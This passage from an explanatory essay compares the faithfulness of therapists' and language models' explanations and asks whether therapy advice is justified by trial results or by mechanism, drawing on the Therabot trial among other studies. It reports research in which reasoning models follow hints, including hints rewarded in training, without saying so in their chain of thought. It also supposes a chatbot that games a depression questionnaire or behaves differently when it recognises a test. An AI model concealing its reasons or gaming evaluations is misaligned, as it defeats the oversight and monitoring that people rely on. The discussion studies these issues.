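Morris and colleagues accept that people are far from perfect at explaining their own choices. Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and only 35% to 47% of participants correctly identified the method they had used to combine the attributes, against about 17% for random guessing. The conditions also favoured accuracy, because the researchers had told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose and gave them a complete list of the attributes that varied.

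The two sets of findings are compatible. People seem to know fairly well which of the openly listed considerations mattered to them, but often miss influences they wouldn't count as reasons, such as the position of a pair of stockings. A therapist may therefore be able to say whether a patient's inactivity influenced her more than the patient's poor sleep, but her account is less trustworthy on whether the workshop, the patient's manner or the time of day made a difference.

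### What therapists know about their own work

Studies of therapists mostly test something easier to measure than faithfulness. A small exception, a study of seven clinicians and 30 clients by Castonguay, Scott and colleagues (2017), tentatively suggests that therapists can describe fairly accurately which types of technique they use. This doesn't show that they know why they use them. Other research has examined whether therapists know how well their work is going.

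In *An Investigation of Self-Assessment Bias in Mental Health Providers*, Walfish, McAlister and colleagues (2012) asked 129 mental health professionals in private practice to compare themselves with peers who had similar credentials. On average, they placed themselves at about the 80th percentile. A quarter placed themselves at the 90th percentile or above, and nobody chose below the 50th. They believed that 77% of their clients improved and fewer than 4% got worse, and nearly half said that none got worse. Earlier research on routine care had found that about a third of clients improved and 8% got worse.

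Only 26% of the professionals who received the survey returned it, and the more confident ones may have been more likely to respond. The researchers also had no data on how these clinicians' clients had fared, so some may have been as good as they thought.

*A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk* (Hannan et al., 2005) compared therapists' predictions with what happened to the same clients. Lambert, who worked on the study, gives the details in *Progress Feedback and the OQ-System* (2015). Over three weeks, 40 therapists, half of them trainees, said after each session whether they expected the client to end treatment worse off than at the start. They knew that about 8% of clients would probably get worse. Of the 550 clients, 40 did. The therapists predicted deterioration for three clients and were right about one. A trainee made the correct prediction.

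Deterioration was rare enough that it made sense to predict against it. A therapist who always predicted that clients would not get worse would have been right about 510 of the 550, one more than the participants managed together. But such a therapist would never find the clients who need a different treatment. According to Lambert, a statistical method based on a questionnaire that clients filled in identified 36 of the 40 clients who got worse. The study's abstract gives different figures for formal monitoring, 85% by the third session and 100% by the end of treatment. These rates are informative only alongside the number of false alarms, because a method that flagged everybody would also catch all 40. Lambert is a partner in the company that sells the questionnaire.

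Therapists may also fail to notice deterioration that has already happened. *Do we Know When our Clients Get Worse?* (Hatfield, McCullough and colleagues, 2010) examined therapists' notes on 70 sessions. Before each session, the client had reported clearly worse symptoms than at the start of therapy, but only 15 of the notes (21%) recorded any worsening. The notes recorded worsening in 13 of 41 cases where symptoms had become much worse since the previous session. Therapists don't write down everything they notice, but they seem unlikely to leave out a sharp deterioration they had noticed.

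Therapists' outcomes do not seem to improve on average with experience, which might have been expected to correct these mistakes. In *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?*, Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues (2016) followed 170 therapists and 6,591 patients at a university counselling centre, with an average of almost five years of data per therapist. Patients' average improvement fell by a tiny amount, 0.012 standard deviations, for each year of a therapist's experience, equivalent to about one fewer successful outcome per 148 patients. However, 39% of the therapists improved, and more experienced therapists had slightly fewer patients drop out in the first two sessions. A 2022 replication by Germer and colleagues, listed in FORRT's *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience?*, largely found no association between experience and outcomes.

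None of these four studies tested whether therapists' reasons were faithful. A therapist could know why she recommended bike rides and still misjudge whether they were helping. But therapists who misjudge their results find it harder to correct mistaken beliefs about their own judgement. If a therapist wrongly thinks she has a good instinct for which patients need activation, she can find out only by noticing which of them fail to improve.

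### What language models report about themselves

Many recent language models are reasoning models, which write out a series of intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether this text accurately records how a model reached its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When adding the hint changed a model's answer to the one it suggested, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned relying on the hint.

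Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%. The explanations that left out the hint were longer on average than those that included it, so brevity doesn't explain the omission. The researchers also trained a model in six settings that rewarded it for following a hint to a wrong answer. It learned to follow the hint in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings it mentioned doing so in its chain of thought less than 2% of the time. Such omissions matter to researchers who hope to monitor models by reading their reasoning.

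The percentages are for two models from early 2025, and developers have since released many stronger ones. Changes in training could make explanations more or less faithful, so the same figures may not hold for the models people use in late 2026. Wang reviewed the evidence in 2026 and still concluded that researchers need to test whether a chain of thought is faithful rather than assume that it is.

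Researchers can also look inside a model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, added 36 and 59. One set of internal components estimated the rough size of the sum, while another calculated its last digit from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and adding the tens.

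The school method was a plausible explanation and would have produced the right answer, but it didn't match the computation the researchers found. The model had probably learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and had learned to add separately. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's account of people who explain their choices with theories they picked up from their culture. A chatbot trained on textbooks about depression could similarly cite a patient's inactivity as its reason because textbooks do.

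However, models can sometimes predict their own behaviour better than outsiders can. Binder and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict how they would respond to a question without answering it, and each model predicted its own responses better than a different model could. This advantage appeared on simple tasks but not on more complex ones. Predicting an answer is also easier than explaining it, so the result is only modest evidence that models have private knowledge of themselves.

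*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) reports experiments in which language models tuned computer programs and explained why their changes should work. When the models could observe little of what determined the result, they succeeded more often than they correctly explained their success, by 31 percentage points. When they could observe more, the gap was 30 points in the other direction, and they often diagnosed a problem correctly but failed to fix it. Their explanations were coherent in both settings. The experiments covered only two technical tasks, and they tested the models' understanding of the programs rather than of themselves, so they concern the treatment mechanism. A chatbot could therefore be wrong about why bike rides help as well as about why it recommended them.

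### Whether the therapist or the model is more opaque

Therapists and language models can both give sensible reasons for a recommendation that are not its real cause. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* uses evidence of human opacity to argue that people hold AI to an unrealistic standard. But the experiments do not show whether therapists or models explain their judgements more faithfully. Chen and colleagues' 25% and the 13% of swaps that people noticed immediately come from different tasks and measure different things. Nisbett and Wilson also admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no better. A fair comparison would give therapists and current models the same cases, with the same changes, and score their explanations the same way.

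The clearer difference is that researchers can investigate a model more thoroughly than a therapist. They can give a model the patient's message, then run it again from the same starting point without the sentence about cycling. A language model's output is usually partly random, so they may need many runs of each version, but earlier runs don't affect later ones. A therapist who has read one version remembers it when she reads the next. Researchers can give different versions to different therapists, but then they would learn about therapists on average, not the one who advised this patient.

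Researchers can also alter a model's internal components and see whether its answer changes. They have no comparable way to test which processes in a therapist's brain produced a recommendation. This advantage is limited in practice because researchers can inspect every number inside a model without understanding what the numbers do. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and advising a depressed patient involves far more than adding two numbers.

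Outside researchers can study R1's parameters because DeepSeek has published them, but many companies keep theirs secret. The patient could reword her message to the chatbot and see whether the advice changes, a test she couldn't easily run with her therapist, but she couldn't trace the computation herself.

A client may still feel that she understands her therapist better than an AI system. Young (2022), in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable*, describes experiments in which Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues asked people how well they understood decisions about parole, medical scans and hiring. People said they understood a human expert's process better than an algorithm's. When they had to explain the process before rating their understanding, their ratings fell for both, but more for the human, and in some cases the difference disappeared. People seemed to assume that experts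 think the way they themselves do.

This assumption has some basis, since a patient and her therapist are both human and will share many ways of thinking. It may help the patient guess what her therapist will say next. It is less useful for finding out what made her therapist recommend bike rides, because the experiments on stockings and faces suggest that people can be wrong even about what led to their own choices.

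How opaque an advisor is depends on who is asking and what she wants to know, so neither the therapist nor the model is more opaque in every case. For a researcher with full access who wants to know whether the mention of cycling affected the advice, the model is less opaque than the therapist. If she wants a complete account of how the advice was produced, both are opaque, though she has better tools for studying the model. Both are largely opaque to the patient, who has neither the tools nor the access, and the reasons they give are not enough for her to tell which is more faithful.

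## Justifying advice by its results

The patient cannot tell whether her therapist's reasons or the chatbot's are faithful, but she may not need to if trials have shown that the advice works. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued for judging medical AI by its results. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI has to be explainable. It found no consensus, but other writers repeatedly mentioned London as the figurehead of the side that puts accuracy first.

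### Treatments that worked before anyone knew how

London argues that doctors understand far less about the causes they deal with than engineers do. A structural engineer can explain why a bridge needs a beam of a certain thickness because she has a good model of how loads and materials behave. Other people can check her reasoning, and she can use the same model to improve the bridge. Demanding explanations in medicine seems sensible because it is natural to expect the same of doctors. But doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium without knowing how it works.

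London then argues that a plausible theory of a disease can be wrong, and that some such theories have led doctors to harm their patients. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach the final, largest trials fail, although their developers presumably had reasons to expect them to work. A randomised trial can detect a benefit even if the theory behind the treatment is false. He concludes that the results of careful trials are often more secure than the explanations for them.

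Doctors also go beyond the trials, because their patients are often older or sicker than the people who took part. London argues that they do this using associations learned from experience, which nobody else can inspect. An equally qualified doctor might reach a different conclusion from the same facts. He thinks that if opacity is already routine in medicine, it makes sense to judge an AI system by how accurate it is compared with the alternatives. For example, if an opaque program finds 950 of 1,000 cancers and an explainable one finds 900, choosing the explainable program means missing 50 more cancers.

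Researchers disagree about how often people have to choose between accuracy and explainability. Mishra argues in *Black-box AI in Medicine* that explainable models depend on people's understanding of a subject, which may not grow as fast as data and computing power. If Mishra is right, requiring explainability could reduce accuracy especially sharply in psychotherapy, where researchers understand so little about how treatment works.

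Even if an AI system gets good results in general, London wants regulators to limit it to the tasks on which it has proved accurate, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. He thinks developers should test the system on data from varied places, compare it with existing care in trials, and check it again after release.

One of London's examples is a program that estimated pneumonia patients' risk of death. It rated people with asthma as lower risk than average, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved them. The prediction was right for patients who received the usual care, but a hospital that used it to decide who could go home would have endangered those with asthma. Critics treat the case as a reason to prefer programs that people can read, while London concludes that accuracy at one task doesn't justify using a program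 for another. Both lessons seem right. A trial of sending patients home on the program's advice would have exposed the error only after some people with asthma had become very ill, whereas someone who could read the program's rule would have known not to start the trial.

Blackman and Veerapen also quote an objection to the comparison with lithium. A doctor who prescribes lithium may not know its treatment mechanism, but she knows which facts about the patient she considered, so she can withhold it if he is unlike the people in the trials. With an opaque program, she doesn't know the advisor mechanism, so she doesn't know which facts mattered. Blackman and Veerapen reply that she can still compare her patient with the people whose data the developers used. That works if the developers publish the details. The objection also assumes that doctors know what influenced them, but the experiments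 with stockings and photographs give some reason to doubt this.

### Reliability as a justification

Blackman and Veerapen call London's side of the debate the reliabilist camp, after a philosophical theory of what makes a belief justified. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism*, philosophers since Descartes traditionally held that a person's belief is justified only if she can give reasons for it. In "What Is Justified Belief?" (1979), Alvin Goldman proposed instead that a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, a theory called *process reliabilism*. Eyesight and memory usually qualify, while guesswork and wishful thinking do not. A child who sees a dog in the garden is justified in believing that it is there, even though she can't explain how her eyes work.

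Goldman was vague about how often a process has to be right, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) suggests that it must be well above half the time. Advice itself isn't true or false, but it usually comes with a claim that can be, for example that bike rides will probably improve the patient's mood. If the patient's source is usually right about such claims, a reliabilist can say that she is justified in believing this one.

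Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, extended Goldman's theory to computer simulations, which can involve too many steps for anyone to follow and check. Their view, *computational reliabilism*, is that researchers may believe a simulation's results if it is a reliable process. Goldman's theory requires a process to be reliable but doesn't require anyone to show that it is, whereas Durán and Formanek ask researchers to justify the methods they use to establish reliability. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated is worthless if it is supposed to scatter residents at random but doesn't. Requiring such justification creates a chain of justifications, and they admit they can't say where it ends.

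They describe four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- **Verification and validation:** researchers verify that the program solves its equations correctly, and validate it by comparing its results with observations.
- **Robustness:** models with substantially different structures give the same result. One team compared two very different simulations of how an epidemic would spread in Italy.
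- **History:** the methods behind the simulation have a record of successes and failures.
- **Expert knowledge:** specialists judge the simulation to be sound. Durán and Formanek consider this weak evidence by itself.

These don't all work equally well for a therapy chatbot. There are no equations for good therapy to verify its replies against. Agreement among chatbots is weak evidence of robustness, because they learned from much of the same text and may share the same mistakes. A history of use helps only if someone finds out what happened to the users. Experts can review the replies, but therapists often fail to notice when their own clients are getting worse. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from validation, which for therapy means trials.

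Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, applied computational reliabilism to medical AI. They imagine a program that calculates chemotherapy doses and argue that staff may trust a dose because the program is reliable. They doubt that a second program that explains the first would solve opacity, since people would need a reason to trust the explanations too. Yet at one point they call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability, which is hard to reconcile with their main claim that computational reliabilism doesn't require it.

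They also distinguish trusting a result from being justified in acting on it. Suppose a reliable program predicts that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. Among doctors who accept the prediction, some would give antibiotics at once, and others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) found some of these arguments compelling but still saw reasons for fear. As with the antibiotics, a patient can learn from trial results how much her mood is likely to improve, but she still has to decide whether the improvement is worth the effort.

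### Three people who are right without knowing why

Philosophers have tested reliabilism by imagining people who are usually right but can't say how. One is a chicken-sexer who sorts day-old chicks into males and females without knowing what she is responding to, though real chicken-sexers can say more about what they look for. A farmer would still have good reason to employ her, because he can count her mistakes once the chicks grow up. A therapist with a feel for which patients need behavioural activation may resemble the chicken-sexer, but usually nobody counts the therapist's mistakes.

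Laurence BonJour's example is less favourable to reliabilism. Norman is perfectly clairvoyant, but he has no evidence for or against clairvoyance in general or his own powers. His clairvoyance leads him to believe that the President is in New York City. Because this process is reliable, Goldman's theory seems to imply that the belief is justified, but BonJour thinks it clearly isn't. Keith Lehrer's Mr Truetemp raises the same problem. Without his knowledge, a surgeon has put a device in his head that measures the temperature and always makes him believe the correct reading, and he never wonders why he is right.

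Reliabilists have several replies. Goldman later suggested that people keep mental lists of good and bad ways to form beliefs, and that they call Norman unjustified because his method resembles those on the bad list, such as extrasensory perception. This may explain why people react to Norman as they do, but it doesn't show whether they are right. Jack Lyons holds that beliefs not inferred from other beliefs are justified only if they come from a system, such as eyesight, that developed through learning and innate constraints. That would exclude Truetemp's device, and Norman's power too if he acquired it in a freak accident. Another reply is that Norman's belief starts out justified but loses its justification because he has reason to distrust beliefs that appear from nowhere.

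For judging advice, the most useful reply to these examples is to require evidence of reliability as well as reliability itself. Suppose Truetemp compares 100 of his temperature beliefs with a thermometer and finds that all of them were within a degree. He still knows nothing about the device, but he can now reasonably rely on his beliefs because he has the evidence of reliability that he lacked before. Someone who follows an untested chatbot that happens to give excellent advice is in Norman's position, unlike someone who follows a chatbot because it did well in trials. The examples therefore count against relying on an untested source, but not against justifying advice by its results.

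The evidence that advice works has to be independent of the source of the advice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Jonathan Vogel's example of Roxanne, a driver who believes whatever her fuel gauge shows. Each time it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and that the gauge was right again. After many such readings, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. A therapist makes a similar mistake if she concludes that her judgement is good from her own impression of her clients' progress, as does a company that asks its chatbot whether the chatbot's advice helped.

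In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) argues that these models can reliably pass on information but cannot supply a reflective grasp of why it is true, and that people who depend on them may stop trying to understand. Settling for reliability is less of a concern for a patient who wants to get well than for a profession that hopes to improve its treatments.

### Advice that people can check and advice they have to try

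People can trust some answers without a track record because they can check them directly. Suppose a mathematician suspects that *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every whole number *n*, as it is for every *n* from 0 to 39. A chatbot tells her to try 40. She works out that 40² + 40 + 41 is 1,681, which is 41 × 41, so her suspicion was wrong. Her conclusion doesn't depend on how the chatbot found the counterexample or whether it is usually bad at arithmetic.

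Longer arguments can be checked too. If an AI system writes a proof in a formal language, a program called a proof checker can test each step against fixed rules of logic. Mathematicians still have to trust the checker and make sure the formal statement means what they intended, but they don't need to know how the system found the proof.

Scientific predictions are often harder to check than proofs. *Of Opaque Oracles* uses AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of an opaque system that scientists can rely on. Scientists can compare a predicted shape with one measured in a laboratory, though this takes a lot of work. They can also use the predictions they have checked to judge how far to trust the others.

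A patient can check some of what a therapy chatbot tells her, such as the phone number of a crisis line, but she can't tell by inspecting the advice to schedule bike rides whether it will help her. If she follows it and feels better, she won't know whether the rides were responsible, because many people with depression improve over a few weeks anyway. She could alternate weeks with and without cycling, but if activity takes about four weeks to affect mood, as the 313-patient trial of behavioural activation suggested, the comparison would mislead her. And if the advice harms her, she may not be able to undo the harm. The best available evidence is what happened to other people in trials, so the quality of those trials is very important.

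### What the Therabot trial showed

The chatbot Woebot followed a script, so its trial provides little evidence about systems that compose their own replies. Therabot, developed at Dartmouth College, runs on a large language model fine-tuned on expert-curated therapy dialogues. Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and their colleagues published a clinical trial of Therabot in 2025. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* calls it the first clinical trial of a therapy chatbot that uses generative AI.

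The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* describes how the researchers recruited 210 adults with symptoms of major depression or generalised anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. For four weeks, the app sent the Therabot group daily prompts to talk to it. For the next four weeks, the group could use it without prompts.

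On a 27-point depression questionnaire, average scores fell by 6.1 points after four weeks and 7.9 after eight in the Therabot group, compared with 2.6 and 4.2 in the waiting-list group. For anxiety, the effect size was 0.84 at four weeks and 0.79 at eight. For worries about weight, it was 0.82 and 0.63, but the eight-week figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 1.18. Only seven people dropped out.

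Dartmouth reports that depression symptoms fell by 51% among users with depression, but that figure includes the improvement they would have made without Therabot. At eight weeks, people on the waiting list had improved more than half as much as those in the Therabot group. The remaining advantage of 3.7 points is substantial, though comparisons with waiting lists tend to exaggerate benefits. Participants also knew which group they were in, and about 27% were receiving other treatment.

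Jacobson compared the results to those of the best cognitive therapy from a human therapist. Nobody in the trial was assigned to a therapist, so the comparison depends on other trials with other patients. CTBH, the Dartmouth research centre where Heinz and Jacobson work, says future research should compare Therabot with an active control treatment and with a similar amount of in-person therapy.

The trial also tested Therabot under human supervision. Trained staff reviewed its replies after it sent them, and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. Corrections were rare, since users sent about 27,000 messages in total, an average of 260 each. But there was about one safety intervention for every seven users, though some users may have needed more than one. Without the staff,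 some people might have come to serious harm. The results therefore justify relying on Therabot when staff supervise it, but give much less reason to rely on it alone. Heinz said that no generative AI was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health.

Later evidence also suggests a benefit but is weaker. In a pilot from May to September 2025, 305 adults used another generative chatbot built for mental health. They reported less depression and anxiety, and the improvement lasted until a ten-week follow-up. However, the pilot had no comparison group, and some of the improvement might have happened without the chatbot, as it did for people on the Therabot waiting list.

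### How many users it takes to rule out a rare harm

A trial large enough to detect a benefit can easily miss a serious harm. Even if none of Therabot's 106 users had stopped taking a necessary medicine because of something it wrote, the trial could rule out, with 95% confidence, only a risk higher than about 2.8%, or one user in 36. If each user's risk is *p*, the chance that none of the 106 would stop is (1 − *p*)^106, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.028.

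As a shortcut for this calculation, if a harm affects none of *n* people, the upper limit on its risk is about 3 divided by *n*. Ruling out a risk above 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 users with no cases. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, about 100 in a million users would be harmed, but a trial with 106 users would have a 99% chance of including no one who was harmed.

The calculation assumes that researchers would notice every case and recognise the chatbot as the cause. Recognising the cause can be difficult because many harms also happen to people who never use a chatbot. If 1% of depressed people would attempt suicide during a trial without using a chatbot, and a chatbot doubled that risk, researchers would need about 2,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

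Human therapy has the same problem. The trials that compared CBT with other therapies for depression had 52 patients on average. A trial of that size could not rule out a 5% risk of a harm, even if none of its patients experienced it. Even a therapist who saw 50 new patients a year for 40 years would have about an 82% chance of never seeing a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 patients. Pooling trials helps only if they recorded the same harms and tested similar treatments.

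A popular chatbot can reach 30,000 users much faster than any trial could, so monitoring after release could in principle detect rarer harms. But users who are harmed may stop using the app, and the company would then have to find out what happened to them.

### When the results no longer apply

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases people test a system on and the cases they use it on. Blackman and Veerapen cite an AI system for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during training. At a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting produced many images that the system couldn't grade. The critics who raised this example argue that the measured effects of drugs carry over to new places more reliably than those of AI systems. Blackman and Veerapen answer that the fault lay in the system and its training data, and that a system can give a sensible explanation and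 still fail in a new setting. They are right that explanations don't prevent distribution shift, but they also concede that good results in one hospital may not hold in the next.

The Therabot researchers recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms, and about 60% of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree. They acknowledge that their volunteers may have been unusually young, comfortable with technology and open to AI. The results may not apply to an older man who distrusts computers, and are even less likely to apply to someone with psychosis. Trials of human therapy have a similar limit, since most took place in rich Western countries, although the benefits did not seem smaller elsewhere. A good therapist may notice that a patient is unlike those she knows how to treat and refer him to someone else. Researchers have to test whether a chatbot would do the same.

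Philosophers call a version of this difficulty the *generality problem*. Under reliabilism, whether a belief is justified depends on whether the process behind it is reliable, but any process can be described in many ways. The process behind the patient's advice could be described as a chatbot giving advice, this chatbot giving advice, or this chatbot advising a depressed cyclist late at night. Each description may have a different success rate, and the trial measured only one of them. A narrower description fits her case better, but there are fewer results from which to estimate its success rate.

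Reliability can also change over time. A trial of lithium remains relevant because lithium stays the same, but a company can replace the model behind its chatbot overnight and keep the name. The Therabot trial took eight weeks from start to follow-up, not counting recruitment and analysis, and a company might release a new version before such a trial finished. The results might still be informative about the new version if the change was small, but someone would have to show that it was. Therapists change too, but Goldberg and colleagues found that their average results barely change from year to year.

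Other harms take longer to appear than a trial lasts, or fall outside what it measures. Jacobson was surprised that people treated Therabot almost like a friend, and they used it more at difficult times such as the middle of the night. This could greatly help a lonely person, but it could also lead her to spend less time with other people. A study that measured symptoms for eight weeks couldn't show which was more common after a year. Patients can also become dependent on a human therapist, and trials of human therapy can miss this for the same reasons. But a therapist's working hours limit how much time a patient can spend with her, while the chatbot is always available.

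Results are also less trustworthy when developers have optimised a system for the score that they use to judge it. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to lower its users' scores on a depression questionnaire. The chatbot might learn to relieve depression, or it might learn to persuade people to describe the same feelings more cheerfully. Either would produce a good result in a trial that relied on the questionnaire. Therabot's makers trained it on therapy dialogues, so this is less of a concern for their trial. Elsewhere, independent measures such as attendance at work or interviews by outside clinicians would help to detect the problem, but they would help less if the model could recognise a test and behave differently during it. Therapists whose pay depended on questionnaire scores would also be tempted to coach their clients, but each would have to learn how to do it separately, while every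 copy of the chatbot would have learned it at once.

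## Justifying advice by its mechanism

Trials leave some questions unanswered. The Therabot trial, for example, could not rule out a harm that affects one user in 50, and its results may not apply to an older man who distrusts computers or to the next version of the model. Someone who knew why Therabot's advice works, or how the model produces it, might be able to answer some of these questions without another trial. But doctors have often been wrong about why treatments work, and patients have died as a result.

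### What a mechanism adds to a trial

Knowledge of mechanisms can help people tell a real effect from an artefact. In 2001 Leonard Leibovici reported a randomised trial in which patients with bloodstream infections had shorter fevers and hospital stays if someone prayed for them. The patients were ill between 1990 and 1996, but the prayers took place in 2000. Williamson (2019), in *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, treats the study as tongue-in-cheek but argues that nobody should accept the effect, however good the trial, because current science does not allow for a process by which a prayer could shorten a fever that ended years earlier.

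A rough calculation supports this. Suppose a reader thinks retroactive prayer has a one-in-a-million chance of working, and that a trial would find a benefit 80% of the time if it worked and 5% of the time if it didn't. A positive result then multiplies the odds by 16, to about 16 in a million. Williamson points out that critics can call the starting figure subjective. It is, but existing knowledge about mechanisms is a good reason to choose a low one.

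In one less absurd case, two large studies linked heavy mobile phone use to certain cancers. The evidence for a mechanism was weak, so the International Agency for Research on Cancer considered chance or bias the most likely explanation.

Knowing a mechanism can also help researchers judge whether a result applies to people nobody has tested. The agency had no suitable human studies of benzo[a]pyrene, a chemical in tobacco smoke. It still concluded that the chemical causes cancer in humans, because researchers knew how it does so in animals and had excellent evidence that the process is similar in humans. Limonene, a compound in citrus peel, causes cancer in male rats, but through a protein that only male rats have, so the agency did not extend the result to humans. The two chemicals would have looked alike to someone who knew neither mechanism. Similarly, whether trials of behavioural activation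 with therapists apply to chatbots depends on how much of the benefit comes from the therapist.

Knowing a mechanism can also help predict harm. Carey and colleagues give the example of aspirin, which reduces the body's production of prostaglandins. Prostaglandins cause inflammation, but they also help keep the stomach and kidneys healthy. Anyone who knows this has a reason to watch for stomach damage, even if a short trial didn't find any.

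Researchers can also use a mechanism to improve a treatment. The autism therapy that Green studies lasted 12 months, but its effect on how often children started exchanges was largest after six months, which gave his team a reason to shorten it in some settings. When a version for home and school failed to improve the main outcome in a trial of 249 children, the team could see roughly where it had gone wrong. Adults still responded more closely to the children, and the children still communicated more, but both changes were smaller than in the original trial. Green suspects that the children got too little therapy in each setting.

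Even a well-studied mechanism doesn't guarantee that a therapy will work. In a South Asian trial with 261 participants, an adapted version of the therapy produced the same sequence of changes without improving the main outcome. Green warns against treating a change in a mediator as proof that patients have benefited.

### Whether a causal claim needs a mechanism

Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, argued that causal claims in medicine rest on evidence of mechanisms as well as statistics. Philosophers now call this the Russo-Williamson thesis. To establish that a treatment causes an improvement, according to the thesis, researchers normally have to show both that the two are correlated, even after allowing for other factors that could affect both, and that a mechanism links them and can account for the correlation.

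The argument for the thesis is that a correlation can have many explanations. The supposed effect may be the cause, researchers may have treated or measured the two groups differently, or they may have checked so many outcomes that one was likely to differ by chance. If the treatment does cause the improvement, something must connect them, so researchers haven't established the causal claim until they have good reason to believe that connection exists.

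Jeremy Howick objected that doctors accepted aspirin, general anaesthesia and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease on the basis of comparative studies, without knowing how the treatments worked. In *Inferring causation in epidemiology* (2011), Broadbent worries more about the harm that demanding a mechanism can do. In nineteenth-century Vienna, Ignaz Semmelweis found strong evidence that medical students were spreading childbed fever on their hands and that disinfection saved lives. Many doctors rejected his conclusion because he could not offer a plausible mechanism, and women died unnecessarily. Germ theory supplied the mechanism decades later.

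Russo and Williamson had cited the same episode in their favour, since doctors accepted the claim only after germ theory arrived. Broadbent replies that the doctors did wait, but were wrong to. He thinks finding a mechanism is a good goal for research but should not be required before believing in a cause. The requirement is also hard to apply consistently. A mechanism is made of smaller causal steps, and if each step needs a known mechanism of its own, the chain either goes on forever or reaches a step without one.

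Williamson's 2019 version of the thesis avoids much of this criticism. It requires evidence that a mechanism exists, but researchers don't have to know the details, and trials can provide the evidence. If enough large, careful trials find a big effect, and researchers can rule out bias, chance and other non-causal explanations, then some mechanism must connect the treatment to the outcome. Williamson thinks trials are rarely good enough to show this by themselves. He also includes the word "normally" because some causes are absences. For example, failing to treat a patient may cause a blood clot, even though no process can run from a treatment that never happened to the clot. A still weaker version of the thesis would accept either kind of evidence if it was strong enough.

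Williamson's version doesn't support the first claim in the charge of inconsistency, that people may rely on advice only if someone knows its mechanism. A therapy could satisfy his thesis while researchers still disagreed about how it works. His thesis is also about when researchers have established a cause, and a patient needs less evidence than that before she acts. He accepts that acting sooner can be appropriate if a treatment is little burden or if going without it could do a lot of harm. Bike rides for depression meet both conditions.

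### Three plausible theories that failed

Patients who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, which can turn into a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping. In the 1980s many cardiologists reasonably thought that suppressing the extra beats would prevent sudden death, and doctors widely prescribed several drugs that suppressed them.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this by randomly assigning patients to a drug or a placebo. In the final figures for two of the drugs, flecainide and encainide, 63 of the 755 patients who took them had died after an average of ten months (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo (3.5%) (Journal Watch, 1991). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that a follow-up trial of a third drug also ended early because more patients were dying on it,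 although the drugs did suppress the extra beats.

Howick uses this trial to argue that statistical evidence is a better guide than mechanisms. Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, discusses Bennett Holman's different reading. On Holman's account, experts disagreed about the theory from the start, and even one of its leading supporters thought only a minority of patients needed their extra beats suppressed. The drugs' manufacturers supported the cardiologist who led a conference on how to test them. Participants decided that trials could measure extra beats instead of deaths, and the manufacturers' marketing then made the theory look more certain than it was.

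If Holman is right, the trial is a poor argument against mechanisms in general, because the evidence for this particular mechanism was weak. Researchers knew that the drugs suppressed extra beats and that extra beats were associated with sudden death, but they had not shown that suppressing the beats would prevent deaths.

The trial also shows why doctors might still want a mechanism. They then avoided flecainide in patients with many kinds of heart disease, although the trial had included only people who had had heart attacks, mostly within the previous month. Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026), in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, argue that the drug is most dangerous when part of the heart is short of blood, because it further slows electrical signals that already travel poorly there. Some patients without this problem might therefore be able to take it safely. Observational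 studies offer some support, but Karakasis and colleagues don't think they are enough to change practice, which seems wise after what happened with the first theory.

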